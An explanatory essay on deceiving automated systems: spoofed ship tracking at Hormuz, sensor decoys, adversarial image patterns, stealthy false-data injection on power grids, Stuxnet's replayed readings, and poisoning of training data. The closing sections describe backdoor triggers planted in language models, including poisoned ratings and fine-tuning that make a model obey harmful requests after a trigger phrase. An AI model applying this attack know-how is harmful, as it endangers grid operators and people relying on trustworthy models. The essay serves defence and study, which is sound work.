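On 22 November 2026 an Iranian supertanker called *Khat Shekan*, or "Line Breaker", appeared on public ship-tracking sites. By the next day it seemed to have sailed past the US warships blockading Iran, which no Iranian tanker had done since the blockade resumed in July.

A tanker shown on the tracking site MarineTraffic probably did not exist, according to analysts quoted in gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026). It had no earlier voyages and no International Maritime Organization number, which a real ship keeps for its whole working life. Five other tracking and intelligence services had no record of it. MarineTraffic concluded that someone was spoofing AIS, the system ships use to broadcast their identity and position.

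Satellite imagery reportedly supported this conclusion. FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026), a repost from another website, states that images showed no vessel making the reported movements and that the call sign belonged to a chemical tanker then in Spain. But it credits the imagery finding partly to gCaptain, whose article does not mention imagery, and the two accounts give different destinations, one in China and one in Nigeria. The missing records are therefore firmer evidence than the images.

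Looking up a ship's number is also much cheaper than buying a satellite image. The lookup worked here because the forger had not copied a plausible identity. Smugglers have previously used the identities of scrapped tankers, which come with a number and a history. An image could still show that there was no ship in the water if a satellite passed over at the right time.

Nobody has established who sent the signal. Analysts suggested to gCaptain that Iran may have wanted to show it could make monitoring harder. If so, the deception could succeed even if it were soon discovered, because analysts would have to spend more time checking the next ship.

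### Counting ships in the Strait of Hormuz

Ships that switch off their transponders have distorted counts of traffic through Hormuz far more than invented ships have. US forces used aircraft, ships and satellites to count nearly 1,000 commercial transits between the ceasefire of 8 April and early June. Bloomberg counted just over 650 from transponder data, according to gCaptain's *U.S. Counts Far More Hormuz Ship Transits Than Commercial Tracking Data Shows* (2026). Part of the difference probably came from "dark" ships, which had switched off AIS to avoid detection by Iran.

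The practice soon spread. In July the data firm Windward estimated that about 40% of the traffic was dark, according to The Maritime Executive's *Dark Transits of Hormuz and Spoofing Increase as Ships Avoid Omani Route*. By August another firm, Kpler, put the share over two weeks at about 80%, according to FleetLeaks' *Hormuz Oil Traffic Goes 'Dark' as US Flips Iran's Playbook* (2026). By then the US military was supporting night crossings by tankers with their transponders off.

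Official statistics based on AIS became hard to interpret. UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), from the British navy's service for merchant ships, counted 39 transits in the week to 7 August, about 4% of the pre-war average, and warned that its traffic map left out silent ships. The true total would be 65 if 40% of ships were silent and 195 if 80% were, and AIS data cannot show which figure is closer.

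In late September the Joint Maritime Information Center, which issues security advice to merchant ships, reported that independent tracking data showed fewer than ten ships crossing a day, while US naval data showed about 30. The difference does not by itself show that two-thirds or more of the ships were hiding.

A footnote in the advisory, JMIC (2026), shows that the two figures count different ships. The US figure includes only ships that US forces helped, 117 in four days. The tracking figure includes only larger cargo ships that crossed without such help, and excludes those calling at nearby Iranian ports. The two figures should therefore be added, which gives 30 to 40 ships a day if both are daily rates, compared with an average of 138 in 2025. The tracking figure may still miss dark ships. JMIC reported that Iranian forces were putting particular pressure on ships with AIS switched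 on, which gave crews a good reason to switch it off.

Cargo data offers another check, but only a rough one. In the same week, Reuters counted three commodity vessels crossing in a day, while TankerTrackers' satellite sightings showed a sevenfold monthly rise in crude loadings on Saudi Arabia's Gulf coast. Hilotin's *Hormuz shipping mystery* presents this as a sign that the visible traffic understated how much oil was moving. It probably did, but the volume alone does not prove it, because Saudi crude passing through the strait averaged about 2.9 million barrels a day, enough to fill only one or two of the largest tankers. The sightings of ships with their transponders off are better evidence.

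When many ships go dark, a dark ship also becomes less suspicious. Suppose that 5% of ships are smuggling and that 80% of smugglers go dark. If 2% of honest ships also go dark, a dark ship has a 68% chance of being a smuggler. If 80% of honest ships do, the chance falls to 5%, the same as for any other ship. A model that still treated going dark as a sign of smuggling would then flag 80% of honest ships. The tankers that went dark to hide from Iranian drones therefore also made smugglers harder to detect.

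### What radar surveys found

Many vessels are missing from public tracking even in peacetime. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* compared 23.1 million radar detections from 2017 to 2021 with AIS broadcasts. Between 72% and 76% of industrial fishing, and 21% to 30% of other vessel activity, did not appear in public tracking. If a fisheries agency trained a model only on AIS data, that data would cover about a quarter of the industrial fishing that the survey detected.

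Some of these vessels may be hiding, but the surveys do not show how many. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* (2025) found that public systems failed to track 67% of the industrial fishing vessels detected in coastal protected areas between 2022 and 2024, and 80% of those in the areas with the strictest protection. The higher figure might suggest illegal fishing, but the overall share was about the same outside protected areas, according to the University of Montpellier's *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored*. Some smaller vessels have no legal duty to carry AIS, and some broadcasts never reach a receiver. Untracked vessels were also detected in the waters of EU countries, where AIS reporting is mandatory, so the lack of a legal duty does not explain every case.

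The share of longline fishing done by vessels not broadcasting AIS varies greatly from place to place. In *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022) estimated it at about 35% north of Madagascar but only 10% near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands. An inspector therefore needs a local figure to judge whether a vessel that isn't broadcasting is unusual. Radar often misses small boats, and it shows that a ship is present without giving its name.

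### Decoys and altered signatures

An adversary can also build a decoy that looks real to the sensor itself. Military sensors identify equipment by its signature, meaning its radar echo, heat, shape, sound or radio signals. Chinese forces train to alter these signatures with coatings and emitters to make one vehicle resemble another.

In a night exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert, the attacking side used AI-assisted targeting to fire on what seemed to be the defenders' artillery. Many of the targets were decoy guns and what the defending commander called "professional stand-ins", which reproduced the signatures of units and troops. Defense One reports that the attackers revealed their positions by firing, and had lost more than half their fire units by the time the organisers stopped the exercise. It is unclear from the account how much the software contributed to the mistake, or whether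 gunners without it would have held their fire.

Russia attacks Ukraine with large numbers of decoys, which are unarmed foam and wooden drones launched alongside armed ones. They carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar strongly enough to make a small drone resemble an armed Shahed. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) cites media reports that decoys made up half of the swarms, although the headline of a Ukrainian news report it links to gives about 40%. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars.

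If defenders cannot tell decoys from armed drones, they have to fire at both. With one interceptor per target, the cost of stopping each armed drone is

c ÷ (1 − d)

where c is the price of an interceptor and d is the share of decoys. When half the drones are decoys, a $500,000 interceptor means spending $1 million for each armed drone stopped. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs about $2,500, which brings the figure down to $5,000. A cheap enough response thus removes much of the decoys' advantage even if the defender never learns to recognise them, though a large swarm could still exhaust the supply of interceptors.

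These figures show that decoys can drain air defences, but not that they fool AI. Maurin, who fought in Ukraine and founded a company that develops decoys, has a commercial interest in the subject, but calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". A decoy might deceive a classifier the first time it appears, but a system trained on confirmed examples could learn to label it as fake.

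The obvious way to check for a decoy is to use a second kind of sensor. A radar lens does not give a foam drone the heat or engine noise of an armed one. But manufacturers respond by copying more signatures. Chinese companies sell camouflage that covers radar, heat and visible light, and inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts. Each added signature makes a decoy more expensive, so checking more signatures forces the adversary to spend more even when the decoy passes. The checks also take time, which an air defence crew may not have.

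### Patterns that mislead image models

A good decoy would fool a person too, but an adversarial pattern makes an image model misidentify an object that people still recognise easily. In 2013, researchers found that changes too small to see could make a model mislabel a photograph.

One explanation is that an image contains a very large number of values. A simple model multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If all the weights are the same size and an adversary changes every value by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 150,528 times ε times the size of a weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by only 388 (the square root of 150,528) times ε times the size of a weight. The chosen changes are therefore about 388 times as effective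 as noise that looks equally faint. Real image models are more complicated, but they behave enough like this for the argument to be useful.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave another explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, arguing that models rely on faint patterns that people do not notice but that help to predict the right answer. To test this, they altered images so that a model mistook them for another class, then labelled them with that wrong class. A new model trained on these images did much better than chance on ordinary ones. The faint patterns must therefore have contained real information about the classes, which suggests that defenders cannot remove the weakness merely by fixing a programming error.

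A pattern on a real object also has to work despite changes in distance, angle and light. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a stop sign. The target model misclassified the sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. However, when Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) photographed altered stop signs from various distances and angles, a model classified most of the pictures correctly. Attackers can improve their chances by designing a pattern to work across many simulated views. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) used this approach in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* to make a 3D-printed turtle that a model classified as a rifle from most viewpoints.

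A change of model is often a bigger obstacle. Because different models learn similar features, patterns sometimes work on models they were not designed for, but not reliably. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested published attacks on commercial systems. Some attacks succeeded every time against particular functions, but they did not carry over well to other systems, and the overall success rate was much lower than academic results had suggested.

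One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it. To hide a sign from such a system, a pattern has to work in every frame. If it worked in 84.8% of frames, independently, it would have less than a 4% chance of working in 20 frames in a row. Neighbouring frames are similar, so the true chance would be higher, but memory still makes hiding a sign much harder. Memory helps an adversary who wants the system to detect a sign that isn't there. If one detection is enough, a pattern that works in only 5% of frames has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20, again assuming independent frames.

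Designers can require several detections before the system accepts a sign, but the system will then react later to real signs. They can also compare the camera's result with a map of known signs. A map would expose many false signs and supply the information from some hidden ones, but it would be wrong wherever roadworks had changed the signs since the last update.

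## Comparing sources so that one false channel cannot decide

Comparing a tanker's reported position with a radar image exposes a false report only because the crew cannot alter the image. Any consistency check, which tests whether several measurements or reports can all be true together, depends in the same way on data the adversary cannot alter. Power grids are the clearest example because their control rooms have run such checks for decades and the mathematics is simple enough to show exactly when the checks fail.

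### How a control room finds a bad meter

Suppose two power lines feed a town, with a meter on each line and a third meter that measures their total. The lines carry 3 and 4 units, so the third meter reads 7. The control room operators only want to know the flow on each line, so they can use the third reading to check the other two.

Engineers write the relation between readings and flows as:

z = Hx + e

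Here z is the list of readings, x is the list of unknown quantities, and e is the meters' small random errors. The matrix H describes what each meter should read for any given x. In the example, the first meter should read x₁, the second x₂, and the third x₁ + x₂. The software calculates the estimate x̂ that minimises the sum of the squared differences between the real readings and the predicted ones, Hx̂. The differences that remain, z − Hx̂, are the residuals. An alarm sounds if their combined size exceeds a threshold.

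If the first meter breaks and reads 5, the readings no longer add up, because 5 and 4 make 9, not 7. The best fit spreads the discrepancy over all three meters, putting the flows at 4.33 and 3.33 and the total at 7.67. The alarm sounds, but every reading differs from the fit by two-thirds of a unit, so the residuals don't show which meter is wrong. Identifying the faulty meter takes more spare readings, which a real grid usually has. The software can then discard the reading with the largest residual, after adjusting for each meter's precision, and fit the rest again.

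The threshold has to allow for ordinary measurement errors. If each meter is typically off by 0.1 units and the engineers accept a false alarm in 5% of checks, the sum of the two line readings can differ from the total by up to about 0.34 units before the alarm goes off. An adversary who adds 0.1 units to one meter's reading raises the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 9%.

### False readings that fit perfectly

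To tell a bigger lie, an adversary must control a second meter. An adversary who controls both the first meter and the total can make the three readings 5, 4 and 9. Because 5 + 4 = 9, the residuals are zero, and operators believe that the first line carries 5 units.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this works on a grid of any size if the relation between readings and unknowns is linear. They had published a first version in 2009. The adversary chooses the errors c that they want in the estimate and adds a = Hc to the readings. In the example, c is 2 for the first line and 0 for the second, so the adversary adds 2, 0 and 2 to the three meters. The estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the predicted readings move by exactly as much as the real ones:

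(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The false readings describe a state that the grid could really be in, so the residuals stay the same and a lower threshold would not help.

An adversary who can alter only some of the meters has to find a c for which Hc is zero at all the others. Liu and colleagues prove that such a c always exists if the adversary controls more than m − n meters, where m is the number of meters and n the number of unknowns. In the example, m − n is 1, so controlling any two meters is enough.

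Far fewer meters can be enough on a large grid. In simulations of a standard test grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, an adversary needed only ten meters in most cases to put a specific error into one chosen unknown. That is less than 1% of the meters, because the adversary has to control only the few that bear on that unknown.

### Which meters to protect

If nobody can alter the total, reporting 5 and 4 against a total of 7 reveals the fraud. But protecting the total is not enough if the adversary controls both lines, because they can report 5 and 2, which add up to 7.

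*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* gives the general rule that protecting a set of basic measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect such attacks. A basic set contains just enough meters to calculate every unknown. In the example, any two meters form a basic set. If the meters for the total and the second line are protected and read 7 and 4, the first line must be carrying 3, whatever its own meter reads.

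The guarantee is strong but expensive. The 300-node test grid has about 300 unknowns, so its operator would have to protect about 300 meters, a little over a quarter of the total. An operator can also measure some of the unknowns directly with secure instruments called phasor measurement units. *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (2011) gives fast methods for choosing which meters to protect and where to put these instruments.

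### From a false estimate to real damage

Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010), in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, tried the attack on real control-room software connected to a virtual grid of 14 substations. They aimed to falsify the measured flow on a line that nominally carried 260 megawatts. When they changed only that line's meter reading, the software detected and removed the false reading once the error exceeded about 30 megawatts. When they changed seven readings together, they could add 150 megawatts without triggering a bad-data alarm. At 200 megawatts, the software could no longer find a solution.

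The seven readings came from five substations. A substation usually sends all its readings through one device, so an adversary would have to take over five devices, not seven meters. A defender who counts meters will therefore overestimate the number of separate channels.

The attack did have a visible side effect, because the software also simulates equipment failures and warns of any that would cause trouble. The number of warnings rose from 2 before the attack to 27 when the false flow reached 150 megawatts. This might have made operators suspicious, but it might also have led them to act against a danger that did not exist.

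Damaging a grid is much harder than falsifying the estimate. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks*, simulated attacks on an artificial 2,000-node grid modelled on Texas. Grid operators normally leave enough spare capacity to survive the loss of any one line or generator. Because of this margin, even an attacker who knew every detail of the operators' software could not overload a line while the rest of the grid was working.

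The attacker could prepare an overload that would happen if a particular second line failed. This worked for 8 of the 25 lines that were already closest to their limits in such a failure. Most of the overloads were below 10%, which would give operators some time to respond. One attack required control of readings across more than 800 nodes, partly because the attacker had to keep every false load within 10% of the true one to avoid suspicion. Chu and colleagues point out that someone who could cut power lines at will would not need false data.

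However, some adversaries only want money. *Data Injection Attacks on Smart Grids with Multiple Adversaries* (2016) models electricity traders who use false readings to shift prices in their favour. Spare grid capacity would not stop them, because they can profit without overloading anything.

The adversary also needs to know H, which depends on how the grid is connected. Liu and colleagues note that the connections change often and that normally only the control centre has an up-to-date record of them. But an adversary might work out H from old readings. Anyone who collected the three meters' readings for a few days would notice that the third was always the sum of the other two.

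The corresponding relations in a larger grid come from closed loops of lines. In the simplified linear model, the flow on each line of a loop multiplied by the line's reactance (its opposition to alternating current) adds up to zero around the loop, once direction is taken into account. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold*, prove that knowing these relations is necessary and sufficient for an adversary to be able to carry out every undetectable attack on line-flow readings. On a 118-node grid, their method recovered more than 99% of this structure from readings with up to about 6% noise, and about 91% at 10%. They suggest that operators withhold the readings from selected lines so that outsiders cannot reconstruct the loops.

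Real grids follow nonlinear equations, which make undetected attacks harder. According to *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026), defenders lose this advantage if the attacker knows the control room's current estimate. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, show that residual checks can fail under the nonlinear equations too, if the false readings are physically possible. It is still an open question whether an adversary could learn everything needed for the nonlinear case from readings alone. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) also warns that studies can overstate an attacker's reach if they ignore that false readings must agree with the meters the attacker cannot alter.

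### Stuxnet's recorded readings

An adversary who can replace all the readings at once does not need to know any equations. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. According to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), it recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and replayed them in a loop during the attack, so the control-room screens showed normal operation and the automatic alarms did not go off. A residual check would not have detected the replay, because the recorded values had all been true at the same time.

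Such concealment is expensive. Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013) reports an estimate that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack, including building a working replica of part of the plant with real uranium gas. The Langner Group's *Langner's final Stuxnet analysis comes with surprises* (2013) argues that nobody would have discovered the stealthier of Stuxnet's two attacks if a later, cruder version had not attracted attention. If so, most known cases of industrial deception may be the clumsier ones.

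A 21-second loop of recorded sensor data repeats more than 4,000 times a day, and each repeat contains the same tiny random errors, which real sensors never reproduce exactly. Software could look for such repetition, but an adversary could avoid detection by using a longer recording or adding fresh noise.

### A secret test signal

Control engineers can better detect replayed readings by making the true readings depend on something the adversary could not have recorded. The controller adds small random changes to its commands and checks whether the readings show the expected response. An old recording does not show the response to the current changes. This technique is called physical watermarking, and *Physical Authentication of Control Systems* (Mo, Weerakkody and Sinopoli, 2015) explains how to design these changes.

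Suppose that every second a controller randomly sets a motor's speed 1 unit above or below normal. The speed reading responds at once, but it also varies for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 2 units, so the change can't be recognised in a single reading. The software takes each reading's difference from the normal speed, multiplies it by +1 if the controller raised the speed or −1 if it lowered it, and averages the results. Genuine readings give an average of about 1, while replayed ones give about 0 because they are unrelated to the current changes. After 100 seconds, either average is typically off by only about 0.2. An alarm triggered by an average below 0.5 would then catch about 99% of replays, and fewer than 1% of checks on genuine readings would cause a false alarm.

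The signal disturbs the process it protects. Halving its strength would disturb the motor less, but the software would need about 400 seconds instead of 100 to be equally sure. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks*, show how to find the signal that best balances control and detection, even when engineers do not know exactly how the system behaves. *PTMTD* (2026) mentions a variant for power grids that uses the natural variation in wind or solar output as the signal. This avoids adding a disturbance, but an adversary who can measure the same wind or sunlight might predict part of the signal.

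The test also depends on the adversary not seeing the changes as they happen. *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems* criticises earlier designs for assuming that the adversary will not use live access to compute believable readings. Stuxnet's code sat between the controller's program and the machinery, where it could have read any test signal. The signal would still have exposed a simple replay if a separate, uninfected computer had done the checking. To pass the test, Stuxnet's makers would have needed software that simulated the centrifuges' response in real time, which is much harder than playing a recording.

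Similarly, an office that checks identities by video can ask the applicant to make a randomly chosen movement, which a prepared video will not contain. Software that alters live video may still pass the check because it can respond in real time, just as live simulation can defeat a test signal.

### Combining sources when some may be false

An automated system often has to combine several sources' reports of the same quantity into one number. Suppose five firms estimate the waiting time at a port as 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 hours. The mean and the median (the middle value) are both 100. If an adversary changes the highest report to 1,000, the mean rises to about 280 but the median stays at 100. Changing one of n reports by d moves the mean by d ÷ n, so a single false report can move it as far as the adversary likes. Least-squares fitting has the same weakness, so grid operators combine it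 with tests that remove bad readings.

The median stays within the range of the honest reports as long as more than half the reports are honest. If the adversary replaces the two lowest reports with 1,000, the median rises only to 102. With a third false report, it jumps to 1,000. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest, is a compromise between the mean and the median.

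This protection makes the result less precise when everyone is honest, because the median and the trimmed mean make less use of the highest and lowest reports. The table shows how much less precise the result is for five independent reports whose errors follow a bell curve.

| Method | False reports needed to move the result without limit | Extra error when all five are honest |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | None |
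| Trimmed mean (drops the highest and the lowest) | 2 | About 7% |
| Median | 3 | About 20% |

With many sources, the median's typical error is about 25% larger than the mean's, so a system using the median needs about 157 sources to match the precision of a mean of 100. This loss of precision is usually acceptable if an adversary might control a source. The median protects less well when honest sources disagree widely, because the adversary can then move it a long way without leaving the range of honest reports.

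A median is the wrong choice when only one source has access to the truth. If a spy reports that an attack is coming while four satellite systems report nothing unusual, the spy's report will not change the median. In such cases it is better to let any one source trigger an investigation, even though an adversary can then easily cause false alarms.

None of these methods would have caught the false readings among 5, 4 and 9, because two of the three were false. On the 300-node grid, the adversary controlled only ten meters, but they outnumbered the honest meters around the chosen quantity. Designers should therefore count the sources that bear on each decision, not the sources in the whole system.

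### Ten copies of one report

A median protects against a minority of false reports, but an adversary can turn that minority into a majority by getting other sources to repeat a false report. Suppose ten websites report the waiting time at a port. Seven repeat a false figure of 20 days from one press release, while the other three report 4, 5 and 6 days from their own observations. The median is 20 days. If the system counts each origin only once, it has four figures, 4, 5, 6 and 20, and the median is 5.5 days.

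Copied reports also create false certainty. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a port has closed, and that a report of closure is three times as likely if the port has closed as if it hasn't. One such report raises the probability to about 14%. Ten independent reports would raise it to 99.97%, because each one multiplies the odds by three. If all ten copy the same report, the probability should stay at 14%, but a system that treats them as independent will still calculate 99.97%.

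Sources can also overlap without copying everything. If n sources are equally precise and each pair of them has errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging them is worth as much as averaging this many independent sources:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten sources are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never raises that figure above two. Buying another feed of the same kind would then largely waste money.

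A defender can look for shared origins by tracing each channel back to whoever first recorded the data, as in the customs inventory. Ten tracking websites that show a phantom tanker are one source if they all received the same radio message. Two AI models from different suppliers may also make the same mistakes because they were trained on the same data. Outages can reveal undocumented links. If three data feeds stop whenever one supplier's server fails, they probably all depend on it.

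Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers, since honest sources should agree when they are right. Suppose two clerks each make a mistake in 2% of 10,000 records, and each mistake is equally likely to be any of 50 wrong values. If they work independently, the expected number of records in which both make the same mistake is 0.08. If a defender finds 30 identical mistakes, one clerk has almost certainly copied from the other, or both have copied from someone else. A careful adversary can avoid this test by giving each copy different small errors. In that case, it helps to check the timing of the reports or ask how each source got its information.

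Statistically independent sources can still share a weakness. Three thermometers made by different companies have unrelated errors, but if they all report through one network device, whoever controls that device can falsify all three readings. A defender must therefore check whether the sources copy each other and whether one adversary could alter them all.

### Channels the adversary does not control

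Military planners have an old maxim that deception becomes easier as the deceiver controls more of the target's channels of information, and harder as the target gains independent ones. The U.S. Army's deception manual calls this Jones's dilemma, after R. V. Jones, a British scientific intelligence officer in the Second World War.

The first half of the maxim follows from probability. If each channel outside the adversary's control has an independent 30% chance of exposing a lie, the chance that at least one exposes it is 66% with three channels and 83% with five. If the channels share an origin, the combined chance stays much closer to 30%.

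When an adversary gains control of a channel, the defender loses a possible warning and also receives a false confirmation, which is easier to overlook. In the meter example, an accurate total of 7 exposed the false reading of 5, but a false total of 9 supported it.

A customs office that suspects a ship's operator would gain little from buying a second feed of transponder data, because the operator controls what the transponder sends. It would do better to weigh or scan containers with its own equipment. The results also have to reach a person or program that compares them with the declaration. On the night before the Hamas attack, no single Israeli authority saw all the warning signs together.

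## Keeping false material out of training data

Comparing sources at the time of a decision offers little protection if the model was trained on false examples, because it may then misjudge true data. Such poisoning happens before the decision, sometimes years before, and often in data that the organisation did not collect.

### How false material gets in

Developers train language models largely on text copied from the web, so anyone who can publish a page can supply training data. Pages that developers already trust are more useful to adversaries. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads its own copy of the pictures. If the owner of a listed site lets its domain name lapse, an adversary can buy the name and put different pictures at the old addresses. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from the Israeli institute INSS, describes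 how researchers showed in 2023 that they could have replaced 0.01% of such a dataset for about $60, which would be 40,000 pictures in a list of 400 million.

The same researchers looked at Wikipedia, which publishes full copies of itself on a predictable schedule. Developers often train on these copies instead of the live pages. False text added to an article just before the copying starts stays in the copy, even if a volunteer corrects the article an hour later. The researchers estimated that an adversary could reach about 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way.

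False material can also arrive through shared models, because many organisations adapt a model that someone else has trained and inherit whatever went into it. A demonstration called PoisonGPT showed how a tampered model could reach developers who mistook it for a well-known one with nearly the same name. An adversary with access to a model can plant false information in it without needing its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) describes how changing 1.1% of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, planted false medical facts in it. The model did as well as before on other biomedical tasks.

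Many developers also pay people online to label examples. Hershkovitz cites research on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for such work, in which 25% to 35% of responses looked insincere or unreliable. Hershkovitz infers that 3% to 5% of workers, acting together, could systematically alter a model. The researchers did not measure this, but the reasoning is sound, because careless workers' mistakes partly cancel out, while coordinated false labels all shift the model in the same direction.

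Users can poison a model that learns from them. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users fed it racist material, and within 16 hours it was denying the Holocaust and Microsoft had shut it down. Developers now rarely let a model learn so directly from users, but many use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which false ratings trained a model to stop refusing requests that contained a particular phrase. About 5% of the ratings had to be false, far more than an ordinary user could supply.

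Employees and contractors can sabotage training without any of these tricks. Reese and colleagues mention a report that an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance sabotaged the training of a model by changing code, though few details are public. People in at least two armed forces are also considering corrupting an enemy's training data. In the Lieber Institute's 2025 essay on data poisoning, Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues that the United States should poison its rivals' military training data as covert action. American law requires the president to approve such operations and notify Congress. Conti thinks using a compromised engineer on the other side would be the surest method, but also the riskiest. *PLA Daily* has also proposed slipping corrupted examples into an enemy's data.

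### What poisoning does to a model

Vassilev and colleagues classify poisoning by its effect. Availability poisoning makes a model worse overall, targeted poisoning makes it wrong about particular cases, and backdoor poisoning plants a hidden trigger. The table shows each type applied to a bank's fraud model.

| Kind | Effect on the fraud model | What a test on ordinary payments shows |
|---|---|---|
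| Availability | It misses more fraud of every kind | A higher error rate |
| Targeted | It misses fraud at one particular shop | Almost nothing, unless the bank separates the results by shop |
| Backdoor | It passes any payment that carries a certain code | Nothing |

*Trojan Detection Evaluation*, by Majurski, Juba and colleagues, gives a simple example of a backdoor. Someone adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data and labels each one "speed limit sign". The trained model reads ordinary stop signs correctly, but an adversary can make it misread one by sticking a yellow square on it. The trigger can also be something that already exists. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* describes a hypothetical model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians but has learned to classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

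In both examples the adversary needs false labels, which a careful reviewer could notice. Clean-label poisoning uses only correct labels. For example, a fraud ring could buy real goods from one shop for months and pay every bill. The bank would correctly label these payments as honest, and its model would learn that purchases at the shop are safe. The ring could then start using stolen cards there.

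### Moving a fraud threshold

A very simple fraud model shows how availability poisoning works. Suppose that honest payments average $20 and fraudulent ones $100, and that the bank flags anything above the halfway point, $60. A ring then makes payments of $200 between its own accounts and shops, and disputes none of them, so the bank files them as honest. If they make up 10% of the records labelled honest, the honest mean rises to

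0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 200 = 38

and the halfway point moves to (38 + 100) ÷ 2 = $69.

If the bank uses medians instead, the forged records have little effect, because they all lie at the top of the list and shift its middle up only slightly. The table assumes that honest and fraudulent payments each follow a bell curve, with standard deviations of $10 and $20 respectively.

| Records labelled honest | Threshold from means | Fraud missed | Threshold from medians | Fraud missed |
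|---|---|---|---|---|
| All genuine | $60 | 2.3% | $60 | 2.3% |
| 10% forged at $200 | $69 | 6.1% | $60.70 | 2.5% |
| 10% forged at $2,000 | $159 | 99.8% | $60.70 | 2.5% |
| 60% forged at $200 | $114 | 76% | $150 | 99.4% |

As with the port waiting times, the median resists forged values of any size only while most of the records are genuine. In the last row, it does worse than the mean.

Using medians also doesn't protect against the other kinds of poisoning. A few hundred $20 payments with a special code would leave the mean and median unchanged, but a model that uses the code as an input could learn to treat payments with that code as legitimate.

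### How many documents a hidden trigger needs

In the fraud example, the damage depends on the share of forged records. Researchers long described the poisoning of language models in the same way. This implied that larger models were safer, because they train on larger datasets and an adversary would have to plant more text. In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against this view.

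In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and ran every combination three times from different random starting points.

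Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise. The team measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. An earlier experiment was based on an adversary who controlled 0.1%, or about 155,000 documents of the same length in this dataset.

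Larger models learn from fewer examples, as Souly and colleagues point out, and this may offset the extra clean text they are trained on. The rarity of the trigger probably matters too. If the trigger phrase appears nowhere else, more clean text adds no examples that contradict what the model learned about it. In the fraud example, by contrast, every honest payment pulls the mean back towards $20.

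The team got similar results with other behaviours. They taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned a finished model, training it further on a smaller dataset, to obey harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on this attack.

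Some of this would be harder for an adversary in practice. The experiment started with the poisoned documents already in the dataset. Each contained hundreds of random tokens, so a filter for unreadable text might have removed them, though it would probably have let German sentences through. The team trained the models to produce gibberish because they could measure it without further training, but gibberish is very simple to learn. The experiment does not show whether 250 documents could teach a model something subtler, such as adding security flaws to code for one particular customer. The largest model was also much smaller than today's leading ones.

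The main open question is whether such a trigger would survive post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test realistic post-training. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the trigger, and how slowly depended on how the team had mixed in the poison.

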